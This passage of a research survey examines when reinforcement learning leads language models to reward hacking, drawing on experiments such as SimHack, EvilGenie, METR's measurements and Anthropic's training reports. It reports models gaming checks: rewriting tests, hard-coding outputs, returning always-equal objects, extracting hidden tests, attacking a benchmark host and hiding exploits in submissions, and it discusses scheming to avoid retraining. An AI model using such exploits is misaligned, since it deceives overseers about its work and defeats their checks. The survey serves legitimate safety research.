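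To introduce a model to the idea of hacking, EleutherAI trained a version of Qwen3-8B on about 70,000 documents about reward hacking and almost 3,000 more about the exploits in its own coding problems. It released the modified model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, in August 2026. When prompted to hack, the modified model exploited the checker in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original. It mostly used the same three types of exploit as the original, in the same order of frequency. The documents also described other types, but it did not usually try them.

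When many of the training problems were open to those three exploits, GRPO made the modified model exploit almost every problem within tens of steps, but hacking never became common when few of them were. The model knew about the exploits in both cases, so knowledge alone wasn't enough. However, EleutherAI built this model to study hacking, and its training focused on the subject much more than ordinary pretraining would.

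### Which loophole, and how far it spreads

In Countdown-Code, the demonstrations also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. In one game, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, tried a few sums, reached 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from the demonstrations, concluded that no simple combination worked and rewrote the test to accept anything. Neither model found a valid solution, such as 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

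These examples are typical. With the least random sampling, the 3B model hacked only by changing the target, and the 7B model only by editing the test file. The two tricks earn the same reward, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the reward. Some of o4-mini's cheats had disabled the check in the test file, and the 7B model apparently copied this method along with the habit of cheating. The two models differ in size as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. A better test would fine-tune copies of one model on different kinds of cheat.

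Hacking also spread beyond the number game. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, with up to three tests visible for each problem and the rest hidden. Another language model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests. It flagged 4% of them as cheating for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% to 38%. On harder LeetCode problems, the highest share for any model was 14%.

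On HumanEval, the models cheated by writing programs that returned the right answers for the visible tests and nothing useful for other inputs, rather than by rewriting a test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward, not a particular technique. The figures support this, though perhaps less strongly than it seems. They give cheats as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so if training also made a model worse at honest programming, that share would rise even if the number of cheats stayed the same.

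Some models carry such a habit over to new exploits more readily than others. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits but differed in how often they used them unasked, which EleutherAI suspects is why its Qwen models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning.

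A model's first hacks may be accidental. In a later experiment, EleutherAI followed GPT-OSS 20B through supervised training on exploits and measured how often it used kinds of exploit that were not in the training data. At the first checkpoint, it did so twice in about 10,000 attempts. EleutherAI also searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained none of these words, so the model seems to have exploited the checker by accident while trying to solve the problem. Later in training, the words were missing from the reasoning behind only 17% of 192 exploits.

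A keyword search can miss a plan that the model describes in other words, and the training here was supervised, so the exploits came from the data. But in reinforcement learning, an accidental exploit would earn the same reward as a planned one. An engineer who wants to know whether a loophole is available should therefore count how often the model's answers trigger it, as well as how often the model writes about cheating.

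### What this does to the expectation

In Countdown-Code and the experiments with flawed judges, a model could earn high reward by exploiting a loophole with a line or two of text. Most of the models trained without demonstrations still didn't do this, so these results also refute the claim that trained models always learn the useful strategies available to them.

Whether the presumption holds depends on what counts as available. If a loophole is available whenever the model could write out the exploit, the presumption failed for six of the eight models in Countdown-Code and for four runs in which Lyu and colleagues planted nothing. If the model must already use the loophole often enough to produce many rewarded examples in a run of the planned length, most of these cases are no longer exceptions, because the loophole wasn't available to those models.

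The second test is more informative, but it needs a measured starting rate. Lyu and colleagues measured theirs, but in Countdown-Code the fine-tuned models all started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate "near zero", which could mean one answer in a thousand or one in a million. The expected wait for a hack is much longer at the second rate.

The Llama3.1-8B result is the hardest to reconcile with the presumption, because the model's demonstrations included about 190 examples of the loophole in use. If the fine-tuned model was already cheating in one answer in a thousand, and reinforcement learning still didn't make cheating more common, the result is a real exception that needs explaining. If the fine-tuned model never cheated, the fine-tuning had failed to teach it the loophole. A few thousand samples from the fine-tuned model would help a lot in telling which of these happened.

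These runs fit Turner's prediction, based on the route training takes, better than Christiano's, based on the score. After a few demonstrations, a loophole came to dominate runs in which the model would otherwise have missed it, although its reward stayed the same. Christiano's side can reasonably reply that the runs were short. Those against the flawed judges lasted 300 steps, and a strategy that starts at a rate of one in 9,200 might well take over in a much longer run. The reinforcement learning runs in these three projects also used models with no more than 14 billion parameters.

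This strengthens the planning rule, because a small change turned an ignored loophole into the usual strategy. In Khalifa and colleagues' main experiment, the cheats came from a capable commercial model, not from the researchers, and they passed the kind of filter that developers commonly use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had ignored the loophole throughout its first training run, so a team that had watched only that run would have had no reason to expect the result of the second.

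## What decides whether and when a loophole takes over?

Two training runs with the same starting model and the same loophole can end differently. This is partly chance, but the order and difficulty of the training problems and the settings of the algorithm also matter. Deng and colleagues studied these effects by recording 325 reinforcement learning runs under 33 recipes. Each recipe combined a starting model (a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters), a set of training problems in a given order, and settings such as the learning rate. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

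In 305 of the runs, the prompt for each LeetCode problem mentioned a function called run_tests() that would evaluate the model's solution, but didn't show its code. The model could exploit this by writing its own run_tests(), which the grader would then run. In the other 20 runs, the prompt was to write the most minimal code that passed the example tests shown. The model could exploit this by returning the right outputs for those examples and ignoring every other input. A rollout earned 3 points for either a correct program or a successful exploit, plus half a point if the code compiled.

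Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain hacking. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset much later than one that hacked less, so the starting rate did not determine the timing. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt could shift onset considerably. More rollouts per prompt tended to make onset earlier.

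Chance also affected when hacking took over. Deng and colleagues ran eight of the recipes ten times each, and used five runs of each recipe to estimate the median onset of hacking in the other five. The estimates were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. A single run of a recipe therefore gives a team only a rough estimate of when hacking will take over in the next run.

### The race against honest success

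In these environments, a correct program and a successful exploit earn the same reward, so training strengthens both. Under GRPO, the exploit gains most where honest successes are rare. Suppose a model rewrites the tests in 1% of its rollouts on every problem, and the group size is 16. A rewrite then has an average advantage of about 3.0 on problems the model solves honestly 5% of the time, compared with about 0.95 on problems it solves honestly half the time. There are also only five honest solutions for every rewrite on the harder problems, compared with fifty on the easier ones.

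Hard problems also favour the loophole because the few honest successes each strengthen a different solution, while all the rewrites strengthen one habit.

This may explain why a common training practice, putting easy problems first and hard ones last, led to an earlier onset of hacking than many of the alternatives in Deng and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that this ordering concentrates hard problems late in training, and that correct solutions to those problems are too rare to compete well with exploits.

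*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly, using Qwen3-4B and a similar test-overwriting loophole. All ten runs ended in reward hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, compared with six of ten when it could solve 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some takeovers rather than only delayed them.

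Difficulty had a more complicated effect in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Prime Intellect sells training services and promotes them in the same post, so its results need independent replication. The company says reproducing the effect costs under a dollar.

The company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts that met conditions such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for meeting these conditions and a hidden score for including the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The conditions and the way they counted towards the visible score varied between runs:

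| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every condition at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meet only the easiest condition | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one condition | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All conditions, averaged | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven conditions, averaged | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Prime Intellect explains these results as competition between the two scores. If the visible score can still improve, much of each update goes towards raising it. If it is already perfect or out of reach, texts in the same group differ mainly in whether they contain "silver", and that difference determines the update. This explanation fits the first three rows better than the last two, where the visible score rose more in the run in which "silver" spread sooner. Some of these differences could be chance,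 because Prime Intellect gives only one step count for each setting, and Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs varied.

A rule that forbids an exploit can help it spread. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", so using "silver" ruled out a perfect visible score. But the rule also covered many other words, which made the visible score harder to raise, and "silver" spread more readily.

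Making a task easier should protect against exploits that replace honest work, but not against those that add to it, such as flattering a human rater. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced hacking, but in their case a rewritten test earns the same reward as a correct program, so the model gains nothing from it on a problem it always solves. "Silver" earns a bonus on top of the visible score, so even a perfect text can gain by including it. The two rows with a perfect visible score therefore need not contradict Wong and colleagues' finding.

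### How much the starting rate matters

In another experiment, Prime Intellect asked for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. The prompt set no other conditions, so the rewarded word had little to compete with, and its starting rate predicted well how quickly it spread. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended after 100 steps.

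"Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start, but "copper" took only about four times as long to take over. This is close to the sixfold difference that Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO predicts, and far from the twentyfold difference under plain policy gradient.

Prime Intellect's experiment can't support its broad conclusion that rarity only slows a hack down, so no hack is rare enough to be safe. At a rate of 0.16%, a run of 100 steps with 128 stories each would produce about 20 examples of "Tuesday" even if training never made it more common. The empty answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments were far rarer, and they never took over without planted examples.

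The starting rates of the rarest words are also uncertain. All six rates that Prime Intellect gives are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that it sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one. If so, the true rate could be from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

In Countdown-Code's contamination test, the starting rate also seemed to determine when the loophole began to take over, but Khalifa and colleagues changed only the share of cheats in the demonstrations. Deng and colleagues compared starting models and training recipes that differed in other ways, and those differences could outweigh the starting rate.

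For example, suppose one model rewrites the tests in 1% of rollouts and earns the reward in 80% of its honest attempts. A second model rewrites the tests in only 0.1% of rollouts, but earns the reward in only 30% of its honest attempts. Under the replicator equation, if each model's honest ability stayed fixed, rewriting would reach 50% of rollouts after about 23 units of training in the first model and about 10 in the second. The second model would get there sooner because rewriting has an advantage of 0.7 over honest attempts, compared with 0.2 in the first. Among models with the same honest ability, the one with the higher starting rate of rewriting would reach 50% first.

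A starting rate can also mix behaviours that spread with behaviours that don't. In the runs with visible examples, many of the early programs that passed only those examples were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that plainly hard-coded the outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over. One hard-coded program returned the right answers for three sizes of grid and 0 for all others. A failed attempt that happens to pass the examples probably teaches the model little that works on other problems, whereas hard-coding works on any problem with visible examples. Engineers who measure a starting rate should therefore count each kind of exploit separately.

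A prompt meant to discourage an exploit can make the model adopt it sooner. When Prime Intellect told the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took over at step 41 instead of step 64. In a 3B model, it took over at step 53 instead of step 66. Mentioning metals may have made related words more likely despite the instruction to avoid them.

A loophole that is harder to find may still take over, but later. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with hints that gave away the answers. More complicated hints slowed the rise in reward, but the reward eventually came close to its maximum in every case.

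### Why some biases surface late

Tasks such as giving health advice have no tests to run, so developers often have a language model judge each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave such a judge known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B on either health questions or general instructions, using the judge's usual score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that had one particular feature. The feature was a specific set of words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a particular format.

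Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. Wang and colleagues set onset at the point where two things had happened: the bonus had raised rewards noticeably above the judge's usual scores, and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The onset steps ranged from 68 to 478 although the bonus was always the same:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
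| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures the association between the feature and good work in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer had the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer had it. A ratio of 1 means the two were unrelated. Early on, answers with self-praise tended to be worse, so their lower rubric scores offset some of the bonus. This offset was small or absent for blessings and specific words. In terms of the two-strategy model, an equal bonus gave self-praise a smaller net advantage.

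This account fits the order in which exploitation began within each task, but it rests on only six runs, and how rarely the model produces a feature may also matter. Blessings never took over on the instruction tasks, nor did the special format on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model seldom produced these features there and might have exploited them with much more training.

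A feature that is hard to produce can also spread slowly after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the special format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The share of answers using it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The simple two-strategy equation predicts faster growth with a larger bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may have cancelled much of that difference and left the format's difficulty as the main limit on its spread.

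### Predicting a takeover before training

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, combines several of these causes. It doesn't run the language model during a simulated training run. For each problem, it keeps only the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or neither:

1. Sample the starting model many times on every problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. Take the next batch of problems in the recipe and draw random outcomes for each from its current probabilities.
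3. Score each outcome against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the scores to update the probabilities for all the problems, including those outside the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the recipe ends, and record when at least half of the simulated rollouts first hack.
6. Start again from the original probabilities, and repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onset steps.

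The fourth step accounts for how learning spreads between problems. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far shifted the logit for hacking on one problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the simulator updates it by

new Δ = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

where η scales with the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the shift that training has already made, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch, including those on other problems. A similar equation updates the logit for correct answers. With nearly 1,000 problems, there are about a million possible effects of one problem on another, too many to estimate separately. SimHack instead gives each problem a short list of numbers for how it affects others and another for how others affect it. It learns these numbers from a few recorded runs.

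Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe, then predicted onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85, where 1 would mean the recipes were all in the right order. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

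One of the eight recipes had zero error for both methods. Its runs probably never reached onset, since Deng and colleagues counted the final step as the onset of any such run. Without this recipe, the average error would be 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator would still be more accurate. Eight recipes are still few for a rank correlation. The simulator also needs recorded runs with the same problems and loophole, in which researchers have already labelled the hacks, so it can't be used for a loophole that nobody has noticed.

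Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to find better orders for the problems. They designed several by hand, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and used them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders: random, easy problems first, and the problems most prone to hacking first or last. Before onset, the selected orders also produced slightly more correct solutions, a relative gain of 4.7%. The problems, the loophole and its reward were the same throughout, so a prediction based only on the loophole's score would have missed the near doubling in time to onset.

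### Signs in what the model can explain

SimHack bases its predictions on how often a model hacks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign of hacking in what a model could work out about its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known exploits. One exploit was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so it matches any right answer.

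At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers. The scores for correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, those for predicting the grader at step 47, and those for explaining the exploit at step 103. Hacking became frequent only at about step 164, when at least 25% of rollouts contained hacks in two evaluations in a row.

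The model could use an exploit before it could explain one well. In an example from step 40, it returned the object that equals anything and seemed to treat this as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. As in EleutherAI's experiment, the first hacks may have been accidental.

Beigi and colleagues combined the three scores into one, which measured how often the model gave clear and specific answers to all three questions about programs known to be hacks. This score passed its threshold about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. It also predicted later hacking among saved versions of the model that hacked in under 5% of rollouts. Twenty steps later, those with low scores hacked in 5% of rollouts, and those with the highest scores in 37%.

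This comparison holds the current hacking rate fixed, but not the training step. Versions with higher scores probably came from later in training, when frequent hacking was closer anyway, so the step number alone might have predicted much of the difference. A fairer test would compare versions from the same step in runs where hacking became frequent at different times.

An intervention gives some evidence that the ability contributes to hacking. Beigi and colleagues found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with good answers to the three questions. Removing these patterns cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. But ordinary failures against the flawed tests also became more common, so the patterns are not specific to hacking.

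Earlier training can also make a loophole take over sooner. After hacking had become common, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests for 80 steps. Hacking fell from 40% to 3% of rollouts, but the model remained almost as good at explaining exploits. When they brought back the flawed reward, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They suggest that hacking returned faster partly because the model still understood the exploits. The remaining 3% might be enough to explain the fast return, since "midnight" went from 1.6% to half of the stories in 18 steps in Prime Intellect's experiment. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing models that hack equally often but differ in how well they can explain the exploit.

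## Does the expectation grow stronger as models become more capable?

A more capable model has more strategies available to it during training. It can think of exploits that a weaker model can't, carry out longer sequences of steps, and predict more accurately what its grader will accept. But it also completes more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from a loophole. Its developers have also usually seen earlier models cheat, and have fixed or trained against the exploits they know about.

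Invented figures for the coding model illustrate how the expectation can grow stronger or weaker as models become more capable. The waiting times below come from the replicator equation, with each model's honest success rate held fixed.

| Model | Problems | Honest success | Starting rate of test rewriting | Units of training until half of rollouts rewrite the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Original | 30% | 0.01% | 13 |
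| Stronger | Original | 80% | 1% | 23 |
| Stronger | Harder | 30% | 1% | 7 |

In the earlier comparison of two coding models, the stronger one takes longer to adopt the exploit on the original problems. But if its developers give it harder problems, which it solves only 30% of the time, it adopts the exploit in about half the time the weaker model needed. Developers have reason to choose harder problems as models improve, because GRPO gets no signal from a problem that every rollout solves. Whether a stronger model looks safer can therefore depend on whether the tasks stay the same.

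### Training runs at different sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and compared the training reward with a separate measure of the real goal. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the real goal, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

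In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to join a busy highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed, because the highway had far more cars than the ramp, but it also made the average journey longer.

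Other cases were less worrying. In Riverraid, one reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin to do it. This counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the real goal.

A gradual change in capability can cause a sudden change in outcome because training runs have a limited length. If a smaller network takes 250 steps to find a loophole and a larger one takes 150, a 200-step run will end in reward hacking only for the larger network. Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their networks were tiny and learned from scratch, so the results are only a rough guide to language models.

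More recent studies have found effects in both directions. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. In one setup, the reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model judged 42.6% of answers to be reward hacking for the version with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

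The improvement looks smaller by another measure. On a ten-point scale, the judge rated the smallest model's answers an average of 0.98 points worse than before reinforcement learning, and the largest model's 0.64 points worse. The larger models probably had at least as much to gain from refusing, since this reward didn't check whether an answer was correct. Firmer habits from earlier training may explain why they hacked less. Refusing a question also takes no special skill, so this exploit was little more available to larger models than to smaller ones.

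The effect of model size also depended on the algorithm. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme reward that models received only for producing one exact refusal phrase. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with an algorithm called DAPO, but stayed between 67% and 68% with another called RLOO.

Beigi and colleagues found the opposite trend in their programming environment. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of only 8% at the end of training, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families reached 45% to 50%. The exploits require some knowledge of Python, so a larger model may be able to use more of them. But a model that understands exploits better doesn't always use them more. Llama 3 8B Instruct did best of these models on the questions about exploits, yet it hacked less than the other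 instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behaviour.

Neither study separates the effect of a larger model's ability from the effect of how much more reward it could get by using a loophole. Researchers could separate them by training several sizes of one model with the same loophole, giving each size problems that it solves about half the time without the loophole. They would also need to measure how often each size uses the loophole before training. Some parts of the process may not change much with size, since Deng and colleagues used runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict onset in a 4-billion-parameter model.

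### What finished models do in tests

The studies above trained models on a flawed reward and measured the result, so they bear directly on the expectation. Most comparisons of the strongest models test finished products instead. During a test, a finished model may work out an exploit that training never rewarded. It may also avoid an exploit it once learned, because its developers later trained it not to cheat. These tests measure the combined effect of everything the developers did, so they are much weaker evidence about which strategies a model will learn from a particular training process.

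*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could edit any file in its working folder, which contained the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. Nine of the problems were "ambiguous", meaning that the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

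In their own developers' coding tools, GPT-5 hard-coded answers on one of the 145 ordinary problems and four of the nine ambiguous ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three of each. Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models using the same tools for each. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less on both kinds of problem, but there was no clear trend over time across all developers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on the ordinary problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did on the ambiguous ones.

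Programming skill helps less when the tests reject correct programs, so on an ambiguous problem a strong model can gain almost as much from hard-coding as a weak one. This might explain why capable models that rarely cheated on ordinary problems cheated on the ambiguous ones. However, there were only nine ambiguous problems, so a single extra hack raises the hacking rate by 11 percentage points.

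Gabor and colleagues also tested every model on the same problems, so they can't rule out that hacking now happens on harder tasks instead of having declined. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found reward hacking in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts at more complex tasks, or 2.3%. GPT-5's rate on the ordinary problems in EvilGenie was 0.7%, but that rate reflects a single case of hacking, so the difference could be due to chance.

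### Harder tasks and harder exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of the task and the exploit separately. They had models play text games, such as the word-guessing game Wordle, with access to a folder of files. They planted ways to cheat in the folder, including a file with the answer and a bug in the game's code, and a program recorded whenever a model used one.

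Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In Wordle, for example, the researchers cut the guesses from six to two. With two guesses, one model read the game's code and noticed that the game filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. The model planned to exploit this, then found the word in another file.

Models cheated less when the answer file was harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. In the easiest of those cases, a single command to list the folder would have revealed the file, so these two models probably could have found it, but they didn't look.

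Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while keeping a full record of the earlier games. The models often took several games to find the answer file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The models' parameters didn't change between games, so training didn't cause this repetition. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, though, a model could discover a loophole once and use it many times in the same rollout. If the rollout earned a high reward, training would reinforce all those uses together.

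The researchers then tested 12 models on a wider set of 21 games. The average hacking rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, although the two models won about equally often without cheating. The correlation between hacking rate and honest win rate was about 0.33 across all 12 models, but only about 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player. Skill at these games therefore explains little of the difference in how often the models cheated.

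Programming tasks also get harder as they get longer, and it becomes harder to tell cheating from failure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small tool for reading data files to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000 lines of code. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

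But an honest programmer can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones by building features that don't work together. The stronger models' smaller gaps may mostly reflect better programming. Some agents did clearly cheat. One was supposed to build a compiler and instead wrote 2,900 lines that memorised the test inputs.

### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

METR (2026) had trouble measuring the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the model cheated so often. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described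 the expected answer.

Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

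Any plot of cheating against capability therefore depends on whether Sol is placed at 11 hours or at 270. Sol's high rate of cheating is also weak evidence that capability causes cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours, yet METR detected more cheating by Sol. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate.

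There is better evidence that exploits have become more elaborate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) makes this case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. An early example is a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark its testers were using, then tried to find the answers online and decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

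These cases support the claim that more capable models have more exploits available to them, but a collection of striking cases can't show how often models cheat. The comparison with older systems is also uneven, since the boat had no internet access to exploit.

Rogero calls the results mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor, which makes coding software, found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models tests that contradict the task, found the same pattern except among Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found less hacking in more capable models, though their measure has the problem described above. Each exception is a single developer's model family, so differences in how companies train their models may matter as much as capability.

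### What developers see in training

Developers have the most relevant evidence because they can watch large models during training, but they publish little of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. The model also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

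By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

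In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance". It gave no reward hacking rates from successive training runs that would let outsiders check this. Part of the difficulty may come from the number of training environments. If 1 environment in 100 has a loophole, a run with 1,000 environments has 10 loopholes and a run with 10,000 has 100, however capable the model is.

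When Anthropic recreated parts of recent security incidents in simulation, its newer models took harmful actions less often than an earlier one, though still at rates that concerned the company. Anthropic thinks extra alignment training may explain some of the improvement. It also credits its work on removing loopholes, partly because a model it deliberately trained on hackable environments behaved much worse.

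METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies in tests, because they might have learned to evade detection.

The presumption probably grows stronger with capability when an exploit takes skill and the task remains hard for the model, but it may grow weaker when the exploit is simple and the task stays the same. The planning rule may grow stronger in both cases. A model that attacks another company's systems to pass a test can do far more damage than one that edits a test file, so preparing for such behaviour can become more worthwhile even if the behaviour becomes less likely.

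## Does a model that learns rewarded strategies come to pursue reward itself?

The expectation that a trained model will learn the useful strategies available to it covers only what the model does. A coding model that rewrites its tests, for example, could have any of several reasons for doing so, or none. People often use the expectation to predict what a model will want, but that requires further argument.

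The simplest possibility is that the model has a habit of editing the test file when tests fail, without considering who will check the result. Or the model may be reward-seeking, working out what its grader will accept and acting accordingly. Or it may care about something else, and please the grader so that training won't change it or so that its developers will give it more freedom. Researchers call this last possibility scheming, or deceptive alignment.

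All three can produce the same rollouts in training, but they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change:

| Situation | Habit | Wants reward for its own sake | Schemes for another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts rewritten tests | Rewrites them | Rewrites them | Rewrites them |
| The model learns that the grader now penalises rewriting | Probably keeps rewriting them until further training | Stops | Stops |
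| The model is sure that nobody will ever grade its work | Rewrites them | Has no reason to rewrite them or to do the task well | Acts on its other goal |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition includes schemers, because the model may want approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It excludes some models that hack, such as one that always marks difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, will work honestly wherever it thinks honest work will be rewarded.

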